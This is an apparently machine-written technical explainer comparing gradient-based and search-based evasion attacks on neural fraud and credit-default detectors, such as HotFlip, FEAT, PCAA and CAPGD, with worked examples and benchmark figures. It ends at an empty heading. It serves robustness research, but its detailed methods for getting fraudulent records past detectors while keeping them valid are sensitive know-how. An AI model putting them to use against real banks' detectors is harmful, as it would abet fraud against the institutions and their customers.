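# Gradient-based and search-based evasion attacks on neural fraud detectors: how each works and which is stronger

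## The detector, the attacker and what "stronger" means

An evasion attack changes an input to a machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. When the model is a fraud detector, the input is a record of a payment or a credit application, and the attack succeeds if a fraudulent record passes as genuine. Researchers run these attacks on detectors they have trained themselves, mostly on public data, to measure how robust the detectors are. Gradient-based attacks use calculus to work out how a small change in each field affects the detector's output, then alter the record accordingly. Search-based attacks try out altered records, compare the outputs and keep the changes that help. Several groups have compared the two types directly, and their results depend heavily on the rules of the test.

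### From a payment record to a decision

In one simulated card payment from *Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, customer 4961 paid 81.51 at merchant terminal 3412 at 00:02:10 on 1 April 2018. A neural network can use the amount but little else in this raw record, because a timestamp is not a plain number and customer numbers have no meaningful order. The chapter therefore replaces the timestamp with two flags (weekend and night) and the customer number with that customer's transaction count and average spend over the last 1, 7 and 30 days. It replaces the terminal number with the terminal's transaction count and fraud rate over windows of the same lengths, shifted back a week because investigators need time to discover fraud. With the amount, that makes 15 numbers.

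In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Feed-forward neural network*, these 15 numbers enter a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A single output neuron then forms a weighted sum of the hidden values. The result is the logit, the detector's raw output:

$$z(x)=b+\sum_k w_k\,\max(0,h_k(x)),\qquad h_k(x)=b_k+\sum_j v_{kj}x_j$$

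A sigmoid function converts the logit into a fraud probability, $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-z(x)})$. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12.

Under the rule in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*, a transaction counts as fraud if $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and as genuine otherwise. This report uses $t=0.5$ from here on, so a positive logit means "fraud". According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, the 0.5 default is most likely not the best choice when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. A bank that prefers $t=0.2$ compares the logit with $\ln(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$ instead of 0, so an attacker must lower the logit further to make a fraudulent transaction pass as genuine.

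Every step from $x$ to $z$ is a sum, a product or a maximum with zero, so calculus gives the rate at which the logit changes as any one input changes. "Differentiable" means just this. The list of rates, one per input, is the gradient with respect to the input, and for the network above its entries are

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{k:\,h_k(x)>0}w_k\,v_{ki}$$

If the gradient's entry for the (rescaled) amount is 0.8, raising the amount by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.08. The figure is approximate because other hidden neurons may switch on or off along the way. An attacker uses the same chain rule as training, but differentiates with respect to the record instead of the weights, which stay fixed. The formula is undefined where a hidden sum equals exactly zero, but this rarely matters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017)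 derives the equivalent formula for smooth sigmoid neurons and requires only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere.

Decision trees, which many fraud teams use, have no useful gradient, because a tree's output is flat between splits and jumps at them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey, therefore distinguishes neural networks, which can be attacked with a straightforward gradient method, from trees and forests, which need more complex strategies or a differentiable substitute model.

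### The attacker's problem

Take a fraudulent record $x$ that the detector catches, so $z(x)>0$. The attacker wants another record $x'$ with

$$z(x')\le 0,\qquad x'\in V(x),\qquad c(x,x')\le B$$

Here $V(x)$ is the set of valid records the attacker could reach from $x$, $c$ measures the size or price of the change, and $B$ is the budget. Many attacks instead minimize $z(x')$ under the same two restrictions. Biggio and colleagues preferred this because a record that barely crosses the threshold fails as soon as the defender shifts it slightly. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, count any change of decision within the budget as a success. An attack that stops once the decision changes can use less of the budget, so the choice of goal affects any comparison of costs.

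Most of the difficulty comes from $V(x)$. Numeric features such as amounts and counts can move up or down, usually after rescaling to a common spread. Categorical features must first be encoded as numbers, usually by one-hot encoding. A feature with four possible values becomes four numbers, with "b" written as (0, 1, 0, 0) and "c" as (0, 0, 1, 0). The gradient has an entry for each of the four, as if each could vary freely. A small step along it might give (0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0), which corresponds to no category. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, gives the example of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

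One-hot blocks are a special case of validity rules, the conditions a record must meet to be possible. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort these rules into four kinds: fields the attacker cannot change, upper and lower bounds, types (continuous, discrete or categorical) and numerical relations between fields. A borrower can misstate an income but cannot edit the credit bureau's file, so the file's fields stay fixed. Relations cause more trouble. In the loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

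$$\text{instalment}=L\,\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack raises the loan to 11,000 dollars, it must also change the instalment to 365.36 dollars, or any basic check will reject the record. Attacks often do this with a repair step, which recomputes the dependent fields after each change.

History features depend on other features in a similar way. In the Handbook's data, customer 0 pays 123.59 and later the same day 77.34. The average spend recorded with the later payment is 100.465, which includes that payment. If an attacker lowers the payment to 50, the average must drop to 86.795. Studies differ in how many of these relations they enforce. Kireev and colleagues avoided features with mutual dependencies and treated those the attacker may modify as independent, which makes a valid record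 much easier to produce.

The budget $B$ can be measured in different ways. One approach, adopted from research on images, measures change as a distance, which can be the straight-line distance between the two encoded records ($L_2$), the largest change in any single entry ($L_\infty$), or the number of entries changed ($L_0$). Simonetto and colleagues allow an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, and Zeng and colleagues an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1. For images, the distance is kept small so that people do not notice the change. Kireev and colleagues doubt that this reasoning carries over to tables. Moving an amount from 200 to 201 dollars may or may not be noticeable, and nobody can say how "far" an Android phone is from an iPhone, but switching phones certainly costs the attacker something. They therefore set the budget in money, adding up a price for each changed field.

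A distance budget can also unintentionally rule out whole types of change. Swapping one category for another changes two entries of a one-hot block by 1 each, ten times what a limit of 0.1 per entry allows. An attack under that limit can adjust numeric features but can't change the card type. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a first-order stress test rather than a model of what an attack costs, which seems right.

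### What the attacker can see

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. Three levels matter for this comparison. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has the trained network and can compute its gradient. In the other two, the attacker can only submit records and gets back either a score, such as the fraud probability, or just the decision.

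An attacker with the gradient has much more information than one who sees only scores or decisions. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, however many features the record has. An attacker with only scores could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, but a record with 500 encoded features would need about 500 evaluations for a single step. Scores do show whether a change helped, as when lowering the amount takes the probability of fraud from 0.93 to 0.88. An attacker who sees only decisions would see "fraud" both times. An attacker without the gradient can also train a substitute model to imitate the detector and use the substitute's gradients.

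Search-based attacks usually need the detector's scores, and gradient-based attacks need the network or a substitute, so a head-to-head test often compares attackers with unequal information. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, for instance, the search attack uses only the detector's score, while the gradient-based attack uses the full gradient. A win for the search attack in such a test is therefore better evidence of its strength than a win for the gradient-based attack would be.

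### The data

Four public financial datasets recur in this literature, and Zeng and colleagues use all of them. IEEE-CIS contains 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. CCFD contains 284,807 card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Its publishers anonymised the features by blending the original fields into new numbers, so outsiders cannot write meaningful validity rules for it. Sparkov contains about 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent. LCLD contains about 1.34 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, and the detector's task is to predict which borrowers will default.

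LCLD is a loan-default dataset, and a borrower who fails to repay has not necessarily committed fraud. Researchers like it for testing attacks that must respect validity rules, because its fields have plain meanings and real arithmetic relations. Much of the other evidence also comes from related tasks. Simonetto and colleagues, who ran one of the broadest comparisons, tested on LCLD, phishing web addresses, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients, but not on payment fraud. Kireev and colleagues used IEEE-CIS along with Twitter bots and home loans. Findings about how an algorithm handles categories and linked fields probably carry over to fraud detectors, but the exact success rates are much less likely to.

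### Measuring strength

The obvious measure of an attack's strength is its success rate, the share of attacked records that end up misclassified. Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after the attack, so a lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two add up to one only if the attack starts solely from records the model classified correctly. If a detector catches 70 of 100 frauds and an attack gets 40 of those 70 through, the success rate is 40/70, or 57%, while robust accuracy over all 100 frauds is 30%. When a study alters only fraudulent records, robust accuracy is the same as recall, the share of frauds caught. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses it in this sense and reports that the new pre-trained models it tests are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional ones.

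Accuracy is useless here because a detector that approved every payment in CCFD would be 99.83% accurate. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction* to performance metrics cites research in favour of the precision-recall curve for such imbalanced data. Precision is the share of flagged records that are fraud. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the PR-AUC, drops when an attack pushes frauds down the detector's ranking.

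Accuracy and PR-AUC alone do not show whether the altered records could exist. On Sparkov, Zeng and colleagues ran a gradient attack that ignored the validity rules, and a neural detector's PR-AUC fell from 0.626 to 0.005, about what a random ranking would score. They also counted feasible flips, which are altered records that change the detector's decision and obey the rules, and the attack produced none. This count includes changes in either direction, such as a genuine record that the detector starts to flag, so it is not a count of missed fraud. Simonetto and colleagues instead build validity into robust accuracy by scoring a record as correctly classified if the attack returns an invalid version of it.

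Attacks also differ in the resources they need. Kireev and colleagues report the average cost of the successful records, which can make a weak attack look better than it is, because an attack that succeeds only on easy cases will have a low average. The number of queries to the detector matters where the operator limits or watches them, and running time matters to anyone testing thousands of records. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another. Against TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, on LCLD, the gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues needed 5 seconds and left robust accuracy at 27.1%, while an evolutionary search needed 124 seconds and brought it down to 10.7%. The better choice therefore depends on whether the tester needs speed or wants to find the worst case.

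A detector's safety should be judged by the worst case. A successful attack proves that a valid evading record exists, but an attack can also fail because it missed such a record. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack sets that bound too high. Simonetto and colleagues show this on LCLD, where a network called RLN classified 68.3% of the loans in question correctly. An older gradient attack that tries to respect the validity rules left accuracy at 68.3%, so a tester who used only that attack would have called the model perfectly robust. Their improved gradient attack, with the same budget and access, reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

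The way a test handles validity can create the same illusion. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural detector on LCLD without any rules, then discarded the invalid records, which left an average of 3.7 feasible flips over three runs. When they instead repaired the instalment after every step and changed only fields a borrower could influence, the attack produced 2,832.3 feasible flips on the same budget.

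## Changing one feature at a time with the gradient as guide

Small steps along the gradient can produce impossible records, such as a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. Biggio and colleagues noted this problem for discrete features in general. A gradient-guided coordinate attack avoids it by making one complete change at a time, using the gradient only to estimate which change would help the attack most.

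### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose feature $j$ of a fraudulent record has category $a$, and the attacker considers replacing it with $b$. In the one-hot block, entry $a$ drops from 1 to 0 and entry $b$ rises from 0 to 1. A first-order approximation multiplies each of these changes by its partial derivative and adds up the products:

$$z(x_{a\to b})\approx z(x)+\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{jb}}-\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{ja}}$$

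So the estimated effect of the swap is the partial derivative for $b$ minus the one for $a$. Say the gradient's entries for card types a, b, c and d are 0.3, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and the record has type b. Switching to a should change the logit by 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, switching to c by −1.3 and switching to d by −0.8. The attacker wants the lowest logit, so they pick c.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to attack text classifiers, treating each character as a feature and the alphabet as its categories. They ranked swaps by the rise in the classifier's loss instead of the fall in a logit. For a fraudulent record the two rankings agree, because the gradient of the usual loss is the logit's gradient multiplied by $-(1-p)$, which is negative and the same for every swap.

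As with small changes, the estimate is inexact when hidden neurons switch on or off. A full swap is a long step, so the error can be large enough to give the estimate the wrong sign.

The same method works for numeric features if the attacker multiplies the derivative by the size of the change. When some changes cost more than others, the attacker can rank them by estimated drop in fraud score per dollar. Ebrahimi and colleagues made a similar correction for inserting and deleting characters. These edits shift every later character in the word, so they divided each estimate by the length of the change vector.

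### The loop and what it costs

Each round of the attack begins with a forward pass through the network, which gives the current logit, and a backward pass, which gives the gradient. The attacker scores all permitted single changes by subtraction, applies the best one and starts again from the altered record. In the card example, the logit might start at 2.0 and fall to 0.9 after the switch to type c, instead of the estimated 0.7. The next forward pass gives the actual value, and the next backward pass gives the gradient for the new record. The attack ends when the logit reaches zero or the budget runs out.

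A record with 20 categorical features of 10 values each has 180 possible single changes, because each feature can switch to 9 other values. Testing them all exactly takes 180 forward passes, while the gradient gives an estimate for all 180 after one forward and one backward pass. For five changes in a row, each to a different feature, exact testing takes 180 + 171 + 162 + 153 + 144 = 810 forward passes, while the gradient loop takes five forward and five backward passes plus a final check. Testing every possible set of five changes would take about 915 million forward passes.

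The gradient saves less time than these counts suggest, because a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass and a graphics card can evaluate 180 records as one batch. The gradient matters more when features have many values. Two of the studies below use IPS, a set of 242,467 reports of network attacks. Each report has 20 fields, each of which can take 1,103 values, so there are about 22,000 possible single changes to a report.

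Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their attack on a neural network that sorts news articles into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters and kept ten partial solutions at each step. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. For mistakes at 50% confidence, it changed about 4% of the characters on average. A greedy version, which keeps only the best change at each step, did worse, especially at high confidence.

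For speed during training, they also tried a variant that takes the best swaps from a single backward pass and applies them all at once. The first swap changes the record, so the estimates for the remaining swaps are out of date. They describe their full attack as strictly stronger than this variant.

### From random coordinates to gradient shortlists

An earlier attack of this type picks a feature at random at each step. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) proposed it, under the name "coordinate greedy", as a general way to model evasion in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. It minimizes $Q(x')=f(x')+c(x',x)$, where $f$ is the detector's raw score and $c$ is a penalty for the changes, which takes the place of a fixed budget. If the chosen feature is numeric, the attack changes it slightly in the direction opposite to the partial derivative of $Q$. If the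 feature is categorical, the attack tries every value and keeps the best, which takes 9 evaluations in the example above and no gradient.

Such a process can stop at a record that no single change improves, although some combination of changes would. Li and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. If the features have finitely many values, enough restarts will find the best record, and a few were usually enough in their experiments on spam and handwritten digits. In the spam experiments, the encoding also affected which classifiers were more robust. A neural network was more robust than the simpler classifiers when the inputs were continuous word frequencies, but less robust when they were yes-or-no word features.

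Picking features at random wastes steps on those the detector barely uses. Saliency methods instead rank features by the size of their gradient. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a text version, which blanks out the words with the largest gradients. They rated it highly efficient but only moderately successful, and gave the top rating for success to their own Greedy Attack, which uses no gradient. Greedy Attack blanks out each feature in turn, selects the few that matter most and tries the possible replacements for each. In the example above, making five changes this way takes 20 + 5 × 9 = 65 evaluations.

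The size of a gradient is also a questionable guide for one-hot features. If every derivative in a block is 2, the gradient there is large, but every swap has an estimated effect of 2 − 2 = 0. Because the block's values always sum to 1 in a valid record, only the differences between derivatives matter, and the swap estimate uses these differences while a ranking by gradient size does not.

A compromise is to use the gradient to shortlist candidate changes, then test each one exactly. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) starts from forward stepwise greedy search, which uses only exact evaluations. In each round, this search combines every possible new change with every subset of the changes already made, so it can drop changes that no longer help. The number of subsets doubles each round. In the example above, five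 rounds take 180 + 342 + 648 + 1,224 + 2,304 = 4,698 evaluations, almost six times as many as plain greedy search.

In return, the search is guaranteed to move the score at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ times as far as the best possible set of changes would, where $\gamma$ compares what changes achieve separately with what they achieve together. If each change helps less as others are added, $\gamma$ is at least 1 and the guarantee is 63%. If two changes move the score by 0.1 each separately but by 1.0 together, $\gamma$ is at most 0.2 and the guarantee drops to 18% or less. Wang and colleagues link $\gamma$ to how smooth the classifier is. Even the 63% guarantee covers only how far the score moves, so the search can meet it and still fail to get a record past the threshold.

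To reduce the number of evaluations, Wang and colleagues adapt orthogonal matching pursuit from signal processing. In each round they use the gradient to estimate each candidate feature's potential contribution, and run the exact search only on the most promising ones. With a shortlist of 5 features out of 20, the first round takes 45 evaluations instead of 180, though the number of subsets still doubles with each round after that.

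FEAT, from Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, keeps the shortlist but replaces the search with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from a gambler who must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each shortlisted feature is a machine, and the payout is how far changing it moves the classifier towards a wrong answer. FEAT first tries each shortlisted feature once and then repeatedly changes the one with the highest score

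$$B_l=\bar\mu_l+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\bar\delta_l^2\,\log t}{t_l}}+\frac{\log t}{t_l}$$

where $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\delta_l^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $l$'s payouts so far, $t_l$ is how often FEAT has tried it, $t$ counts the rounds and $\alpha$ sets how much to explore. A feature gets a high score if it has paid well or if FEAT has rarely tried it. After a number of rounds equal to a third of the budget, FEAT computes a new gradient and draws up a new shortlist.

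The theory behind such scores assumes that each machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution. In an attack, the payouts drift because each change alters the record that the next change acts on. FEAT restarts often to limit the drift, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have experimental evidence but no proof that this is enough.

### Optimizing probabilities instead of categories

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, go the other way and turn the choice of categories into a smooth problem. Their attack, PCAA, assigns each feature a probability for every category and adjusts the probabilities by gradient. A card type might start at 97% Visa and finish at 80% Mastercard. The goal is a distribution whose samples usually fool the classifier and usually differ from the original in only a few features:

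$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\big[\text{loss}(x')\big]-\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i-\ln\pi_i(x_i)-\zeta\Big)$$

Here $\pi_i(x_i)$ is the probability that feature $i$ keeps its original category. Because $1-p$ is never greater than $-\ln p$, the sum in the penalty is always at least the expected number of changed features, so keeping the sum below $\zeta$ keeps that number below $\zeta$ too.

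Drawing a category at random is a discrete step, so it has no gradient. PCAA instead uses a standard method called the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1, with one of them close to 1. The classifier evaluates a record that contains these numbers in place of a single category, so PCAA can compute the gradient with respect to the probabilities. It averages this gradient over several noise draws, updates the probabilities and repeats.

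Even this attack finishes with a small random search. It samples ordinary records, with exactly one category per feature, and checks whether any of them fools the classifier within the budget. It samples each feature independently, so a record can respect every one-hot block and still break a relation between two fields.

The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of categories or the budget, but it is already large because every step needs a gradient for each noise draw. PCAA also starts afresh on each record, a limitation that *White-to-Black* (2019) criticizes in HotFlip. The Gumbel Attack of Yang and colleagues, an earlier use of the same trick, avoids this by training a network once to propose changes for any record. They rated it efficient but less successful than their Greedy Attack.

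These attacks range from those that rely almost entirely on the gradient to those that only test candidates. The last column of the table refers to the record with 20 features of 10 values each, with 5 features on each shortlist.

| Attack | Choice of feature | Choice of value | Exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAA | gradient | gradient, then sampling | final samples only |
| HotFlip-style swap | gradient | gradient | 1 per change |
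| Shortlist and FEAT | gradient, then testing | testing | at least 45 per round |
| Coordinate greedy (categories) | random | testing | 9 per step |
| Plain greedy search | testing | testing | 180 in the first round |

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues claim that PCAA offers the best balance between strength and time. They tested it on three datasets (IPS, news articles and gene sequences) with budgets of one to five changed features. They mainly compared it with a greedy attack that tries each change separately on the original record, keeps the features with the largest effects and then sets each of them in turn to its best value. On IPS with five changes, PCAA succeeded on 96.6% of the records in 14.6 seconds, while the greedy attack succeeded on 91.2% in 43.2 seconds. A greedy attack that picked its features by gradient took only 4.6 seconds but succeeded on 82.4%. Exhaustive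 search over the selected features was impractical on IPS beyond two changes. With two changes, it took 2,028 seconds and succeeded on 81.2%, while PCAA took 13.8 seconds and succeeded on 80.5%.

PCAA was faster than greedy search only on IPS. With five changes on the news articles, greedy search took 15.9 seconds against PCAA's 17.4, but succeeded less often (86.6% against 90.2%). On the gene sequences, greedy search took 0.9 seconds against 3.0, with 83.7% success against 92.9%.

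The experimental design also favours PCAA in two ways. The greedy attack ranks the features only once, on the original record, so it is weaker than a greedy search that re-evaluates all features after every change. PCAA also gets many more attempts. Xu and colleagues ran it with several values of $\zeta$, drew 100 samples for each and counted a success if any sample worked, while the greedy attack produces only one final record.

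The results with a single change suggest that this matters. On the news articles, PCAA scored 46.3% and exhaustive search 41.2%, even though exhaustive search tests every possible single change. Exhaustive search returns the change with the highest loss, which doesn't always flip the decision when there are four topics. PCAA's 100 samples have more chances to include a change that does.

PCAA did less well in a second test on the news articles. Exhaustive search caused an error rate of 83.1%, PCAA 80.8%, HotFlip 79.7% and the greedy attack with its fixed ranking 74.4%. The exhaustive and greedy figures were almost identical with four changes in the first test, but there PCAA scored 84.7% and beat exhaustive search. HotFlip, which recomputes the gradient as it goes, came within about a point of PCAA in the second test. The greedy attack may therefore be weakened more by its fixed ranking than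 by its lack of a gradient.

Bao and colleagues compared FEAT with forward stepwise greedy search and with the shortlist method of Wang and colleagues. They attacked neural networks that classify network attacks (IPS), Yelp reviews, malware and patients' health records. Each attack had a limit of 1,000 seconds. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate, the average number of queries and the average time per record.

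| Data (most changes allowed) | Forward stepwise greedy | Gradient shortlist | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS (5) | 80%; 37,000; 136 s | 77%; 127; 2.0 s | 92%; 111; 0.28 s |
| Yelp reviews (6) | 97%; 24,000; 0.52 s | 96%; 7,000; 1.25 s | 97%; 887; 0.14 s |
| Malware (14) | 88%; 213,256; 435 s | 80%; 27,758; 360 s | 91%; 5,923; 2.9 s |
| Health records (6) | 84%; 58,000; 482 s | 94%; 35; 27.5 s | 94%; 20; 0.35 s |

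FEAT was the fastest on all four datasets and had the highest success rate or tied for it. Its lead over greedy search in success rate may not mean it is the stronger attack, because the time limit may have stopped some greedy attacks that would have succeeded. Greedy search fell behind only where it took minutes on average. On the Yelp reviews, where it needed half a second, the two tied at 97%. The comparison also uses the form of greedy search that needs the most computation, with its doubling subsets, so it doesn't show how FEAT would do against the plain form.

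The query counts also need some caution. FEAT's 111 queries on IPS are fewer than the 1,103 values of a single field. That is hard to reconcile with Bao and colleagues' formula, in which each round tries every value of every shortlisted feature. Fewer queries also don't always mean less time. On the Yelp reviews, the shortlist method used less than a third of greedy search's queries but took more than twice as long, because ranking features by gradient also takes time.

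The gradient contributed to FEAT's success. Bao and colleagues also ran a version that picks its shortlist at random, and its success rate on IPS was 74% instead of 92%. On the health records both versions reached 94%, but the random one needed 7,108 queries instead of 20. GradAttack, which picks replacements by gradient without testing them together with the changes already made, worked less well than FEAT. It had success rates of 59% on IPS, 67% on malware and 78% on the Yelp reviews.

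None of these datasets contains payments, and their size makes the gradient so useful. A fraud detector whose categorical features have only a few values works with data closer to the gene sequences of Xu and colleagues, which have 60 features with 5 values each. On those sequences, an exhaustive search over the five most influential features succeeded on 92.6% of the records in 8.3 seconds, practically the same rate as PCAA's 92.9% in 3.0 seconds. A tester with a detector like that can check the candidates exactly. The shortlist becomes much more useful when merchant or device codes take thousands of values.

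## Following the gradient while keeping the record valid

Changing one feature at a time suits categorical features, but most fields in a loan application are numbers, and an attack can shift all of them at once. A projected gradient attack takes a step along the gradient, moves the record back to the nearest permitted point if the changes exceed the budget, and repeats. The method comes from research on images, where almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. That is not true of loan records, so researchers have had to add ways to enforce the validity rules, and the results depend heavily on which one they use.

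### Projected gradient descent on a record

The attack raises the detector's loss $\ell$, which for a fraudulent record means lowering the logit. Each iteration computes

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla \ell(x^{(k)})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection back into the budget. Suppose a record has two rescaled features, the gradient has length 1 and equals (−0.6, 0.8), and $\eta$ is 0.3. Each step then changes the features by −0.18 and 0.24. After two such steps the record has moved by (−0.36, 0.48), an $L_2$ distance of 0.6. If the budget is 0.5, the projection shrinks the move to (−0.30, 0.40). Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection instead cuts each feature's change to the limit separately.

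The attack can enforce some validity rules easily, by setting the gradient to zero for fields the attacker cannot change and clipping the other fields to their permitted ranges. Relations between fields are harder to enforce. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran the plain attack on a neural network for LCLD. It fooled the network on 22.2% of the loans, but none of the altered records were valid. On CTU-13, a set of botnet traffic with 360 relations between features, it fooled the network every time but again produced no valid records.

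Another approach is to run the attack first and then use a mathematical solver to find a valid record near the result. On LCLD, the solver found one for only 2.4% of the loans. On CTU-13, it always found one, but the networks classified every corrected record from both datasets correctly.

### CPGD: turning rules into penalties

Their alternative, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), adds a penalty to the attack's objective for each rule. The penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the violation gets larger.

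| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ must be one of several values | distance to the nearest of them |
| both of two rules | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules | smaller of their penalties |

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the example that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A record with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2. The attack subtracts all the penalties from the loss and follows the gradient of the result:

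$$\mathcal L(x)=\ell(x)-\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x),\qquad x^{(k+1)}=R\Big(P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\nabla\mathcal L(x^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

$R$ is a repair step, which in CPGD covers only rules whose penalties the attack leaves out of the gradient.

On LCLD, CPGD found valid records for 61.7% of the loans and fooled the network on 22.0%, but did both at once on only 9.85%. If validity and evasion were independent, the overlap would be about 13.6%, so achieving one seems to have made the other harder. On CTU-13, CPGD had no success. The 2021 paper attributes this failure to the 360 penalties, whose gradients can point in different or even opposite directions.

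Equality rules cause a further problem, because a penalty gives the attack a direction to move in but not a point at which to stop. If two fields that should be equal differ by 0.03 and the step is 0.05, the difference alternates between 0.03 and −0.02 and never reaches zero, the only valid value.

### CAPGD: the same idea with better steps

In their 2024 paper on Constrained Adaptive Attack, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD performed poorly because of how it searched. It used a fixed step-size schedule, took no account of its progress, didn't check validity between iterations, and always started from the original record. Their improved version is called CAPGD.

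The schedule alone was a serious handicap. CPGD's step size at iteration $k$ out of $K$ is

$$\eta^{(k)}=\epsilon\cdot 10^{-(1+\lfloor k/\lfloor K/7\rfloor\rfloor)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget. With the ten iterations and budget of 0.5 in the 2024 tests, the step size is 0.05 at first, then 0.005, then 0.0005. If each gradient has length 1, as is usual in $L_2$ attacks, all ten steps together cover less than 0.056, about a ninth of the budget.

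CAPGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ (1.0 here), which is enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. It also halves the step size if the best objective value so far has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. With ten iterations, the checkpoints are at most three steps apart, so a single failed step triggers a halving at the next one. Even with a halving at every checkpoint, the last step size would be about 0.03.

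CAPGD also uses momentum, which means that each move combines the new gradient step with the previous move. It first computes the ordinary projected step $z^{(k+1)}$ and then sets

$$x^{(k+1)}=R\Big(P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the gradient step would lower a feature by 0.4. The new move lowers it by 0.35 if the previous move lowered it by 0.2, but by only 0.25 if the previous move raised it by 0.2. Taking a smaller step when the direction reverses reduces zigzagging.

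The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. The random start makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a region where every record is invalid.

Finally, CAPGD applies the repair step at every iteration for each rule that sets a field equal to a formula. It still handles inequalities, such as the rule on open accounts, with penalties.

### The repair step on a loan

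The earlier loan of 10,000 dollars has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. Suppose raising the loan by 1,000 dollars would lower the logit by 0.4 with the instalment fixed, and cutting the instalment to 320 dollars would lower it by 0.3 with the loan fixed. A gradient step that treats the two fields as independent makes both changes and should lower the logit by 0.7. But the resulting record is impossible, because the larger loan requires an instalment of 365.36 dollars.

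The repair step keeps the loan at 11,000 dollars and resets the instalment to match. The instalment therefore rises by 33.22 dollars instead of falling by 12.14, which at the same rate adds about 0.82 to the logit. The larger loan still lowers the logit by 0.4, so the net rise is 0.42. The repaired record is valid, but the detector scores it as riskier than the original.

The gradient's entry for the loan was misleading because it left out the effect on the instalment. The chain rule gives the full effect of changing the loan $L$ when the instalment $I$ follows the formula:

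$$\frac{dz}{dL}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial L}+\frac{\partial z}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{dI}{dL}\approx-0.0004+0.0247\times0.0332\approx+0.0004$$

Each extra dollar therefore raises the logit, so the attacker should ask for a smaller loan. CAPGD doesn't make this correction, because it computes the gradient as if the fields were separate and repairs the record afterwards. When a repair undoes the benefit of a step, the attack has to rely on its smaller later steps and its second start. It keeps the best record it has found. A repair can also push a record back over the budget, so the attacker has to check the distance again at the end.

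### What the improvements achieved

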